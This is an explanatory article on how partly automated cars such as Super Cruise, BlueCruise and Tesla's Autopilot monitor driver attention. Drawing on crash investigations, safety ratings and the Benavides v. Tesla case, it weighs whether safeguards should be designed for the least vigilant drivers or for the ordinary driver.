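# Designing driver-assistance safeguards for the least vigilant users rather than the average driver

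## How partly automated cars check that the driver is watching

Partial automation continuously steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to act. General Motors sells it as Super Cruise, Ford as BlueCruise, and Tesla as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Such a car can go many miles without help, but it is not designed to handle every situation. Most of these cars therefore have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to infer whether the driver is paying attention from gaze, head position, eyelids or hands on the wheel. Drivers vary greatly in how well they watch, so it is not obvious which driver a carmaker or regulator should have in mind when deciding how strict the monitoring should be.

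### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Partial automation is Level 2. According to *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on driver attention, the car handles either steering or speed at Level 1 and both at Level 2, but the human still monitors the surroundings and steps in when something goes wrong. At Level 3 the system also monitors the surroundings, and the human is only the fallback. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, says that up to Level 2 you are driving, even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering.

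A car's automation level describes how the driver and the car divide the work of driving, and a buyer can learn little from it about how capable the car is. Full Self-Driving is still a Level 2 system, and the owners using it remain responsible for the car throughout, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), under which Europe and many other countries approve these systems, likewise does not transfer responsibility from driver to car. It acknowledges that a system may fail to recognize some conditions or to follow every local traffic rule, and it relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate, which makes the driver's attention part of the safety design.

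The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, calls partial automation a convenience feature. It has found no evidence that the feature makes driving safer, and it warns that drivers' attention can wander more easily when they use it.

### Why people watch a reliable machine badly

Psychologists have known since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth studied radar operators, that people get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they look for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. McWilliams and Ward report that most of the loss comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. The loss is more likely when the task demands little and the signals are rare, as is largely true of supervising a car on a highway. They cite an on-road analysis that found drivers had to interact with the car only once every 150 to 250 miles.

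The review offers two explanations for why drivers' attention fades. One is that holding attention on an undemanding task still uses it up, a condition researchers call passive fatigue. The other is that the mind wanders, perhaps to ward off boredom. Only two of the 20 papers in the review's table tested drivers on a real road. The rest used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, so the size of the effect in traffic is less certain than its existence.

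Automation complacency is a related failing, in which people check a machine too little because it has been working steadily. The classic demonstration is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people did four 30-minute sessions of a computer flight simulation, doing a tracking task and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or a low level, or alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people working with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those working with alternating reliability.

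When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well, however reliable the automation was. That result may not carry over to driving, because drivers with nothing else to do tend to find something. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, a review of the fatigue literature, describes people whose vigilance has declined as prone to both drowsiness and distraction, and likely to take up tasks unrelated to driving. A bored driver who picks up a phone is then dividing their attention, which is the condition in which complacency appears.

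*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, found complacency in novices and experts alike and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Better engineering may make complacency worse. The preamble to the UNECE regulation warns that the better the system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less closely they will supervise it over time. The feature itself is therefore partly responsible for driver inattention, which makes it harder to treat careful and careless drivers as two fixed groups.

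### Watching the hands and watching the eyes

Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) explain in *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for the British transport department, that most cars that require hands on the wheel check for them with a sensor that measures torque, the twisting force in the steering. A hand on the wheel resists the motor slightly. The software registers the hands as off only after it detects no resistance for some period, so the first warning tends to come late. Touch sensors in the rim are quicker. One supplier says its version responds in under half a second and can distinguish a full grip from a palm or a fingertip.

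Either way, the sensor measures contact with the wheel, which is rather weak evidence that the driver is looking at the road, since someone can hold the wheel with one hand and read a phone in the other. With many torque systems, an occasional nudge of the wheel is enough to dismiss the warnings.

A camera can check more directly whether the driver is watching. GM TechLink's *Super Cruise Disengages or is Unavailable*, a bulletin for repair technicians, describes a system with an infrared camera on the steering column and infrared lights in the wheel. The system produces what the bulletin calls an estimate of the driver's attention state, which the car uses to enable or disable Super Cruise. Systems of this kind generally track where the eyes are pointing, and use the position of the head if they cannot find the eyes. Under the UNECE regulation, a driver is visually disengaged when the gaze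 or head points away from every area relevant to driving at that moment, and the instrument panel does not count as relevant. To count as engaged again, the driver must look back for a sufficient time, which cannot be less than 200 milliseconds.

Cameras sometimes miss inattention and sometimes give attentive drivers false alarms. Sunglasses, low sun, a badly calibrated camera or a steering wheel in the line of sight can all degrade the reading. Drivers who look at the road while thinking about something else are harder to detect. Carsten and colleagues note that people who are daydreaming or absorbed in a hands-free call glance around less and stare straight ahead. A simple gaze tracker treats that gaze as attentive. Vehicle manufacturers told a European Commission working group that their technology could not detect this kind of inattention, and the same limitation is acknowledged in the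 UN regulation.

Sleep and illness are also hard to detect. In *General Safety Regulation*, a study for the European Commission of monitoring in more highly automated cars, Huysamen, Collins and Wardle (2021) wanted systems to track whether the driver was present, awake, attentive, busy with something else or suddenly sick. They reported that technical limits still prevented reliable, continuous monitoring of drowsiness and cognitive attention. Cadillac's *Super Cruise*, GM's current guide for owners, still warns that the system cannot determine whether the driver is awake, asleep, impaired or properly focused. Some of that is presumably legal caution, but the warning is notable because GM's hands-free system depends on a camera pointed at the driver's face.

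Monitoring a driver's hands catches different lapses from monitoring their eyes, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) requires a system to do both for a good safeguard rating. Of the 14 systems IIHS rated under its March 2024 protocol, none was rated good for driver monitoring, two were acceptable, four marginal and eight poor. The ratings cover cars from the 2021 to 2024 model years, and software has changed since.

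Railways instead require train drivers to keep operating a pedal, handle or other control. If the driver stops, an alarm sounds and then the brakes come on. This confirms that the driver can respond, but it doesn't check where he or she is looking. Carsten and colleagues doubted that the method would work in cars, because constant requests to confirm attention would annoy drivers and might make them look away from the road.

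### From reminder to lockout

Suppose a driver using Super Cruise turns to look at something on the passenger seat. A light bar on the steering wheel, which is solid green while the car is steering itself, begins to flash green. This is the attention reminder, the first and mildest alert, and it stops if the driver looks up again. Otherwise the alerts escalate. The bar flashes red, and beeps sound or the seat vibrates, and then a voice prompt plays. If the driver still does nothing, according to Cadillac, the car slows in its lane and eventually brakes to a stop, the system disengages, and an adviser from GM's OnStar service calls into the car to check on the driver.

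The car requires stronger proof of attention as the alerts escalate. At the green stage, looking at the road is enough, but at the red stage the driver has to take the wheel. GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features* specifies that the driver's hands must be on two of the wheel's sensing zones to cancel the alert immediately. Steering or pressing a pedal can also cancel it, but GM deliberately made those methods harder so that a bumped wheel or a pothole doesn't cancel the alert.

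After a driver has failed to take over, Super Cruise stays unavailable until the driver restarts the car. Refusing the feature for the rest of a trip or longer is called a lockout. The UNECE regulation prescribes a similar sequence of steps, in which the car asks the driver to put hands on the wheel, then to look at the road, then alerts the driver to take direct control, and finally makes a safe stop. Makers may skip or combine steps. The regulation's lockout is more lenient because it is compulsory only when prolonged inattention has triggered the stopping procedure more than once in a trip. Restarting the car clears this lockout too.

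In an American survey that Carsten and colleagues cite, 44% of Super Cruise users and 38% of Tesla Autopilot users had experienced a lockout.

### What a designer can change

Designers can make this sequence stricter or looser by changing what counts as inattention, how soon the alert comes, and who may use the feature.

Defining inattention means deciding, for instance, whether a driver may look at the center screen, or how to treat one who repeatedly glances away but never long enough to trigger an alert. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to have a strategy for these repeated short glances. The definition also covers the driver's hands, but this part is changing. UNECE's *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026) provides for phases in which the car does not ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel, along with stronger monitoring of disengagement. Norway's delegate welcomed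 the better monitoring but worried that allowing more hands-off driving would bring these systems too close to fully automated ones.

The system alerts a driver who has looked away for a set number of seconds. An earlier alert catches more lapses but also interrupts more harmless glances, and drivers who find the warning oppressive may switch it off where they can. Shortening the delay doesn't help if the system counts a look at the center screen as watching the road, because the timer never starts.

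Access to driver assistance can depend on the person or the trip. Super Cruise will not run while Teen Driver, GM's setting for young drivers, is active. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that drivers in the Netherlands must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch on Tesla's system. A lockout restricts access only after the driver has failed to respond.

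A designer can make any of these settings a uniform safeguard, with the same thresholds and penalties for every driver, or an adaptive safeguard, which varies with the driver's current measured state or past recorded behavior. *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use* (Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino, 2021) recommends escalating reminders, consequences for drivers who keep ignoring them, and a design that all users can understand without training. It warns against adopting only some of its recommendations, because a partial set could make disengagement more dangerous.

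### Who the least vigilant users are

The least vigilant drivers are inattentive for different reasons. Some are habitually careless. One Tesla owner told NBC News that he sleeps while the system is running, and that the taboo against this has faded as the software has improved. NBC's investigation, which Popa summarizes, found 43 videos of Tesla owners sleeping or not paying attention in the driver's seat, 17 of them posted in 2026. The videos establish that this happens, but because people chose to film and post them, they can't be used to estimate how often.

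Other drivers may normally be careful but are temporarily impaired because they are drowsy, drunk or ill. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a US congressman, has objected to a Tesla message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" (Full Self-Driving) when the car detects that they are drowsy. The message promotes the feature just when the driver is least fit to supervise it. A third group deliberately fools or blocks the camera to prevent alerts.

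The same safeguard will not work equally well on careless drivers, drowsy drivers and those who deliberately misuse the system. A careless driver can respond to a reminder, and the threat of losing the feature may change the habit. Someone falling asleep may react to a chime and then drift off again, so detecting the drowsiness and bringing the car to a safe stop matter more. A shorter timer does nothing against deliberate misuse, because the sensor already registers an attentive driver, so the sensor itself has to be harder to fool. The UNECE regulation requires makers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means the ways a maker could reasonably expect some users to go against the instructions.

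Not everyone fits these groups. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, points to a Tesla advertisement featuring a 93-year-old, who must still watch the road according to the company's fine print. The people who most need such a feature may be the least able to supervise it, even if they are careful and mean well, and strict monitoring could stop them from using it.

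There are three main options for whose behavior should determine the safeguards. One is to design them for the least vigilant users and apply them to everyone, since these users are the most likely to be looking away when the car makes a mistake. Another is to design them for the ordinary driver. The argument for this is that people who get unnecessary alerts will ignore them or stop using the feature. The third is to have the car monitor each driver and adjust the safeguards, so that they are strictest for those who are not watching.

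## The case for setting safeguards by the least vigilant drivers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, has pressed for this approach since 2020. In 2018, a Tesla Model X running on Autopilot, Tesla's older partial automation system, failed to detect the lane markings at an exit ramp in Mountain View, California, and hit a highway divider. The driver was playing a game on his phone and died in the crash.

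In response, NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring systems that would minimize disengagement, prevent complacency and "account for foreseeable misuse of the automation" (recommendations H-20-3 and H-20-7, respectively). It also asked NHTSA to make the standards compulsory for new cars with partial automation (H-20-4). NTSB's recommendations are not binding.

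The phrase about misuse matters most. Drivers who follow the manual watch the road, so a standard written only for them would hardly need driver monitoring. NTSB does not use the term "least vigilant users", but it distinguishes unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering, from intentional misuse, such as texting or watching videos, and wants monitoring that deals with both.

NHTSA at first took a different view. In its June 2020 reply, it stressed that it expected drivers using these systems to stay fully and continuously engaged (NHTSA, 2020). NTSB had also asked it to examine whether foreseeable misuse made Autopilot unreasonably dangerous. NHTSA answered that it had not found a defect investigation warranted, but it opened one the following year.

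The standards never appeared. SAE did not respond, and in March 2026 NTSB closed H-20-7 as a failure. It replaced the other two recommendations with H-26-4, which no longer calls for jointly written standards and only asks NHTSA to require better monitoring. NTSB (2026) says the monitoring must at least warn about short glances that add up over time, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, and space its alerts to minimize the time the driver's eyes are off the road.

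### Who bears the risk

The case begins with the risk to people outside the car. In the two Ford BlueCruise crashes that led to H-26-4, three people in other vehicles died and both Ford drivers had minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed include one in North Carolina in 2023, in which a Tesla at highway speed struck and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. Drivers who switch on partial automation have chosen to use it, have had the chance to read the warnings and get a more restful trip, but the child was exposed to the risk without any choice or benefit.

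Drivers get hurt too, as in Mountain View, and people endangered strangers by driving carelessly long before cars could steer themselves. But here a company is selling a feature that makes inattention easier. If IIHS is right that the feature is a convenience with no demonstrated safety benefit, strict monitoring is clearly better than lax monitoring, because preventing injuries to other people matters more than the comfort its users would lose.

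The case for strict safeguards is harder to make if the feature prevents crashes. *Driver Monitoring Principles*, from the carmakers' trade association Auto Innovators, maintains that driver-assistance systems can help save lives by assisting drivers and reducing human error. If that is true, monitoring that annoyed people into switching the system off would also lead to deaths, and the safety of other road users would no longer be enough to determine how strict the monitoring should be.

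### What makers can foresee

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles, points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that blaming people "will not stop the next crash", though he grants that it is tempting. His point addresses the usual objection that a driver who ignores the instructions is to blame for what follows. After a crash involving an inattentive driver, Koopman would ask whether the monitoring detected the inattention and whether the car then did anything to reduce the risk. If the monitoring missed it, he counts that as a shortcoming of the system that contributed to the crash, whatever the driver also did wrong.

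Koopman reports that people have fooled the sensors by attaching devices to the steering wheel to imitate the pull of a hand, wearing sunglasses to block gaze tracking, and holding phones above the wheel so that the camera registers a driver facing the road. He also reports that some people seem to buy these systems planning to use them to get home drunk, and may think this is the safer choice. Once such tricks are widely known, a maker can hardly call them unforeseeable. Auto Innovators includes "misuse and abuse" among the subjects of its own principles, so the industry accepts that the problem exists, even if it may favor a different remedy.

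Koopman accepts that makers cannot prevent all sophisticated misuse and asks them to make a reasonable effort to prevent foreseeable misuse. This leaves a good deal of room for argument about what is reasonable, but it answers the complaint that designing for the worst users means designing for every conceivable saboteur.

The 43 videos that NBC News collected are recent evidence on the same point, though some may be staged. The Reuters story *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) describes them as "appearing to show" people asleep. NBC also reported that some drivers said they could evade Tesla's cabin camera by wearing sunglasses or obstructing it, according to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026), the press release for a congressman's letter that cites the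 investigation.

Even if every clip is genuine, the collection doesn't show how often drivers fall asleep with the system on. The same 17 videos from 2026 could come from a year in which 17 drivers fell asleep or one in which 17,000 did, and calculating a rate would also require the number of hours people drove with the system on. A rise in the number of videos wouldn't prove that the habit is spreading, because more people may be using the system or more passers-by may be filming them. Police stops have the same weakness, because officers catch only the drivers they happen to see. Ontario police charged a Tesla driver with sleeping at the wheel in November 2026, one of several such cases that year according to *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026).

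The foreseeability argument requires only that the behavior exists and that makers know about it. Deciding how much to inconvenience everyone else to prevent it requires knowing how often it happens, which the videos cannot show.

### What an average leaves out

Average behavior can hide an inattentive driver even when most of a carmaker's customers behave well. Suppose nine of ten drivers using the same system look away from the road for 1 second at a time, and the tenth looks away for 11 seconds. The mean is 2 seconds, the longest single glance that NHTSA's guidelines recommend for in-car devices. A designer who checked only the average would conclude that the group was within the limit.

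At 30 meters per second, about 67 mph, the nine drivers each travel 30 meters without seeing the road. The tenth travels 330 meters.

Using the average also underestimates crashes. If a stopped truck comes into view 5 seconds before the car would hit it, a driver will fail to see it before impact only by looking away for all 5 seconds. A glance of 1 or 2 seconds is too short for that. The tenth driver, who looks away for 11 seconds, will fail to see the truck whenever it appears during the first 6 seconds of that look. If each driver looks away once a minute, the tenth will fail to see about one such truck in ten, or one in a hundred across the whole group. Ten drivers who all matched the average would see every truck in time to notice it before impact, so a safety estimate based on the average driver would leave out all of these crashes.

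The example also suggests that a rule strict enough for the tenth driver need not burden the other nine. An alert after 3 seconds of looking away would interrupt the tenth driver after 90 meters, but the others would never trigger it. A uniform safeguard can therefore burden inattentive drivers much more than attentive ones, which is probably the best argument for it.

This reasoning uses invented numbers and assumes a perfect sensor. Real monitoring systems sometimes give attentive drivers false alarms, and a stricter setting may give them more. Data from real driving are also needed to determine how far risk is concentrated in a few drivers.

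### The Autopilot investigation

The fullest official evidence for this view comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which opened in August 2021, according to Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that investigators set aside about half of them because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated.

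In 111 of the remaining 467 crashes, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road. In another 145, the car left a wet or otherwise slippery road. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.

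Investigators could work out for 109 of the frontal crashes how long the hazard would have been visible to someone watching the road. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

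More than half of these drivers had at least 5 seconds to react. Vehicle records from 135 incidents show that in 82% of them the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had also met Tesla's monitoring requirements at the time, so the system had classed them as attentive.

This is strong evidence that the monitoring missed dangerous inattention, but weaker evidence about who was inattentive. NHTSA studied crashes, which naturally involve many inattentive drivers, and its figures don't distinguish habitual offenders from ordinary drivers who had one serious lapse. The agency also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly learns remotely of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbag deployment. NHTSA therefore relied on the circumstances of the crashes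 and on a comparison with other makers' systems.

That comparison led NHTSA to call Tesla "an industry outlier". Autopilot was easy to switch on and took a large share of control, and drivers could use it in slippery conditions where Tesla advised against it. If drivers tried to adjust the steering themselves, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its automatic steering, whereas the other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. Yet Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were watching the road were weak. NHTSA criticized this mismatch and held it responsible for "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". By that reasoning, a system that does more, in more places, needs stronger monitoring than a modest one, so no single level of strictness suits every system.

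Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected cars in December 2023. Electrek (2024) notes that the company disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings. A software update made visual alerts more prominent and made assisted steering simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks when drivers used assisted steering away from controlled-access highways, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention.

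Four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency had also run tests with the camera obscured and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. Tesla had said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. This is a basic error when designing for the least vigilant drivers, since the people who most need a safeguard are presumably the least likely to turn it on.

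By late January 2026, 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99% of the total, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This doesn't show whether the update works, which is the subject of NHTSA's query. The agency does not appear to have published a decision. NHTSA is also investigating about 3.2 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving, but that case concerns how the system performs in poor visibility.

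### Testing against a driver who is not watching

IIHS reached a similar position from the research on complacency. Its *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) warns that reliable automation makes people less vigilant, even when they understand its limits and have resolved to concentrate. If so, a careful owner may become one of the least vigilant drivers on a long, dull trip.

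IIHS therefore recommended several kinds of monitoring at once, including a measure of how quickly the driver responds to attention reminders. Its proposed escalation sequence resembles Super Cruise's but adds brake pulses before the car slows to a stop. Drivers would be locked out of the system if they received too many reminders or let the car reach that last step. Monitoring can detect inattention only after it begins, so IIHS also wanted to prevent it by keeping drivers involved in the driving. It opposed automatic lane changes without driver input and steering that switches off when the driver makes a small correction.

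The institute's March 2024 ratings put these ideas into practice. The overall results, in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), were even worse than those for driver monitoring alone. Of the 14 systems, only Teammate on the Lexus LS was rated acceptable, while two were marginal and 11 were poor. In January 2026, IIHS's list still showed the same systems under the same protocol. The age of the ratings matters particularly for Tesla, because both of its systems ran software from before the December 2023 recall.

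In the tests, engineers deliberately misused the systems. They covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, looked down, took their hands off the wheel or, in hands-free systems, held a foam block the size of a phone. A system should refuse to start in these conditions, or issue an alert if it is already running. IIHS calls for two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, a third kind or an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds, and a slowdown by 35 seconds at the latest, reasoning that anyone who ignores alerts for that long is either in distress or misusing the system. The emergency requirements also include calling for help and locking the driver out, and only GM's Super Cruise met them all.

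These limits are less strict than they may sound. A car moving at 30 meters per second covers 300 meters in 10 seconds, so a system could meet the IIHS limits and still let the tenth driver in the earlier example travel most of the way without a warning. Seven of the 14 systems did not give two kinds of alert even within 15 seconds.

IIHS's president, David Harkey, took some comfort that in each category at least one system did well, which suggested that the fixes already existed. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls strict safeguards impractical, although the best rating for driver monitoring was only "acceptable." The ratings are less useful for judging the drawbacks of strict safeguards, because none of the seven categories counts false alarms. A system that constantly pestered attentive drivers could in principle score very well.

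### Designing for a range of people

Ergonomists rarely design for the average person. A car seat that suited only people of average height would suit few buyers, so designers often work to a range from a small woman at the 5th percentile to a large man at the 95th. They also consider which end of the range matters for a given part, since a doorway has to clear tall people and an emergency handle has to be within reach of short ones. By analogy, driver monitoring should be designed for drivers at the inattentive end of the range.

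The analogy supports looking beyond the average, but vigilance is much harder to treat this way than height. An adult's height barely changes from day to day, while the same driver may be alert in the morning and nearly asleep at midnight, and may watch less closely after a month of faultless automation than on the first day. Koopman notes that the time people need to perceive a problem and begin to respond varies with the individual and the situation, from a fraction of a second to tens of seconds for complicated decisions. Designers have no agreed table of vigilance in which to look up the 95th percentile.

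Drivers can also change their behavior in response to monitoring, whereas people can't change their height to suit a doorway. Some drivers respond to a stricter camera by covering it. The share of users a design covers matters more for monitoring, too. Someone too tall for a car seat is uncomfortable and can buy another car, but a monitoring system designed for 95% of drivers would leave out the 5% who are most likely to hit somebody else.

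The percentile may make more sense applied to driving time rather than to drivers. A designer would then ask how the system performs during the most inattentive 1% of the minutes in which people use it, regardless of who is driving. Those minutes would include drunk and habitually careless drivers, along with careful drivers who are tired. This approach fits what IIHS says about reliable automation and avoids sorting drivers into good and bad. It would still require makers to record and share far more data than they do now. NTSB found that without federal recording requirements, data on basic facts, such as whether partial automation was active before a crash, remain inconsistent and often unavailable to investigators.

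The last difference is that a high doorway does short people no harm, whereas with today's sensors, monitoring strict enough for drivers' least attentive minutes will sometimes set off an alarm when a driver is watching the road.

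## The case for setting safeguards by the ordinary driver

Most people who use partial automation will never have a crash that better monitoring would have prevented, but nearly all of them will hear the alerts. The case for designing safeguards around these drivers is that needless alerts have drawbacks, which can eventually outweigh the benefit of preventing crashes. Tesla (2025) made a legal version of this argument after a Florida jury found the company partly to blame for a fatal crash, telling the court that the law could not require a car that would be "less useful or more unsafe for most drivers".

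One argument for setting safeguards by the ordinary driver is fairness, since careful drivers otherwise put up with interruptions because of careless ones. The more serious argument is safety, because a driver who gives up the automation to avoid the interruptions may end up driving by hand with nothing checking their attention.

### Alerts that drivers stop heeding

A driver who hears a chime while looking straight at the road learns that the chime is sometimes wrong, and may respond more slowly when it is right. Since most drivers are watching the road most of the time, even a fairly accurate system can direct many of its alerts at people who don't need them. Tesla similarly argued that if cars braked automatically for objects outside their lane, they would also brake for threats that weren't there, which could cause crashes and teach drivers to ignore warnings.

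Alerts may also add to the driver's workload. *DEV* (Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a proposal for automation that adapts to the driver and the road, cites research suggesting that warning systems can have this effect. It also notes that some drivers never activate the automation in their cars. The paper mentions both points only in passing, and neither establishes how many needless alerts it takes to make a driver stop using a system.

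Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe safety ratings, overhauled its tests for 2026 partly because consumers criticized "annoying warnings or intrusive interventions", according to Autocar's *New NCAP crash tests target "annoying" ADAS, reward buttons*. But complaints are a poor measure of how many people switch a warning off, because drivers who don't mind it have little reason to write in. We also can't tell from complaints whether the people who switch it off crash more often.

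According to IIHS (2024), most drivers leave crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking on all the time because these features are unobtrusive in normal driving. Attention reminders, by contrast, are obtrusive on purpose. Partial automation is also easier to abandon than emergency braking. Drivers have to switch it on for each use, which IIHS says most do only occasionally, so a driver who is fed up with the alerts can stop using it without changing a setting.

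An alert can also come on too rarely to help. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate, compared insurance claims for Mazdas from the 2015 to 2023 model years with different packages of safety features. Claims generally fell as Mazda added features, but the package that added Driver Attention Alert, meant to detect tired or distracted drivers, brought no further reduction. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) suggests that the alert may have come on too rarely to make a difference, since it starts working only after about 20 minutes of driving between 41 and 86 mph. It is a much weaker safeguard than the camera systems in hands-free cars, so this result can't be used to judge those systems.

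Euro NCAP can now penalize driver monitoring that annoys drivers. The July version of its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires a test driver to take each car onto public roads and note irrelevant warnings, such as a distraction alert while looking at the road or a drowsiness alert while feeling wide awake. If Euro NCAP finds serious problems with driver acceptance and can attribute them to a particular feature, it may withhold or withdraw that feature's points, including those for driver monitoring. The procedure doesn't specify how many false alarms would count as serious, so penalties depend largely on Euro NCAP's discretion.

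Under the same procedure, testers check that the monitoring is on at the start of every journey, that a single quick button press cannot turn it off, and that drivers cannot adjust its sensitivity. They also test it while wearing a cap, a hat, sunglasses or a face mask. A maker that wants full points therefore has to reduce both misses and false alarms, which probably means better sensors. It can't simply shorten the timer until the system catches everyone, or let irritated customers make it less sensitive. The procedure thus takes the ordinary driver's complaint about false alarms seriously without making the monitoring lenient.

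### The driver's responsibility

Carmakers often respond to criticism by pointing to the driver's responsibility. Tesla has repeatedly said that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, according to an Associated Press (2025) article on NHTSA's investigation into 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws in Full Self-Driving mode. Many of the drivers in those reports said the car gave no warning before it did something unexpected. Drivers can meet this responsibility only by watching continuously, which people do badly when they rarely have to intervene.

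Ford also pointed to the driver when NTSB criticized BlueCruise in March 2026. According to Shepardson, it noted that the driver in one of the two fatal crashes was impaired by alcohol, and it promised to consider NTSB's recommendations seriously while encouraging responsible driving. Ford has a point, because a drunk driver is dangerous in any car and sober customers might wonder why they should get more alerts because of one. But alcohol explains only one of the crashes, and neither driver tried to brake. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with the updated version of BlueCruise.

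Nissan responded to criticism differently. After IIHS rated the company's system marginal in 2024, Nissan said it was evaluating the results and would keep working with the institute, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024).

The argument from responsibility went before a jury in the Florida case, *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, Insurance Journal (2026) reports.

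Tesla maintains that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla says that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It defends monitoring drivers through the steering wheel by saying that this was normal for hands-on systems and that only four cars at the time used a camera to monitor the driver.

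In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla's appeal object to making the company add technology "to neutralize the risky behaviors that some users would engage in". They argue that such features might make the product less useful or less safe for everyone else. They also point out that almost any safety feature, even a seat belt, can be misused.

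One of Florida's tests for a defective product is whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect "when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable ...". The Chamber quotes these words in full, but when it sums up a maker's duty three pages later, it mentions only use "as intended". The omission matters because reaching for a dropped phone while driving is a highly foreseeable mistake, and an ordinary consumer might well expect a car that monitors attention to detect it.

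The steering-wheel data are also awkward for Tesla, because they show that McGee passed the car's test of attention while groping for his phone. He had at least one hand on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash, which Tesla offers as proof that he was in control. Tesla has a stronger argument when it says that nobody can know whether a camera alert would have made him look up. Autopilot had previously locked him out for taking his hands off the wheel, and he evidently did not become a careful supervisor.

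The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The plaintiffs had also complained about where Autopilot could be used, its automatic braking and its warnings, so Tesla's 33% share of the blame can't be attributed to weak monitoring alone. The verdict does show that jurors can hold a driver mostly responsible and still fault the design.

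Who was hurt may also have mattered. The first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury put no blame on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. *Benavides* was the first of these cases with a victim outside the car. Two verdicts on different facts don't establish a pattern, but the driver's responsibility is a much better defense when the victim is a driver who ignored the instructions than when it is someone standing beside a parked car.

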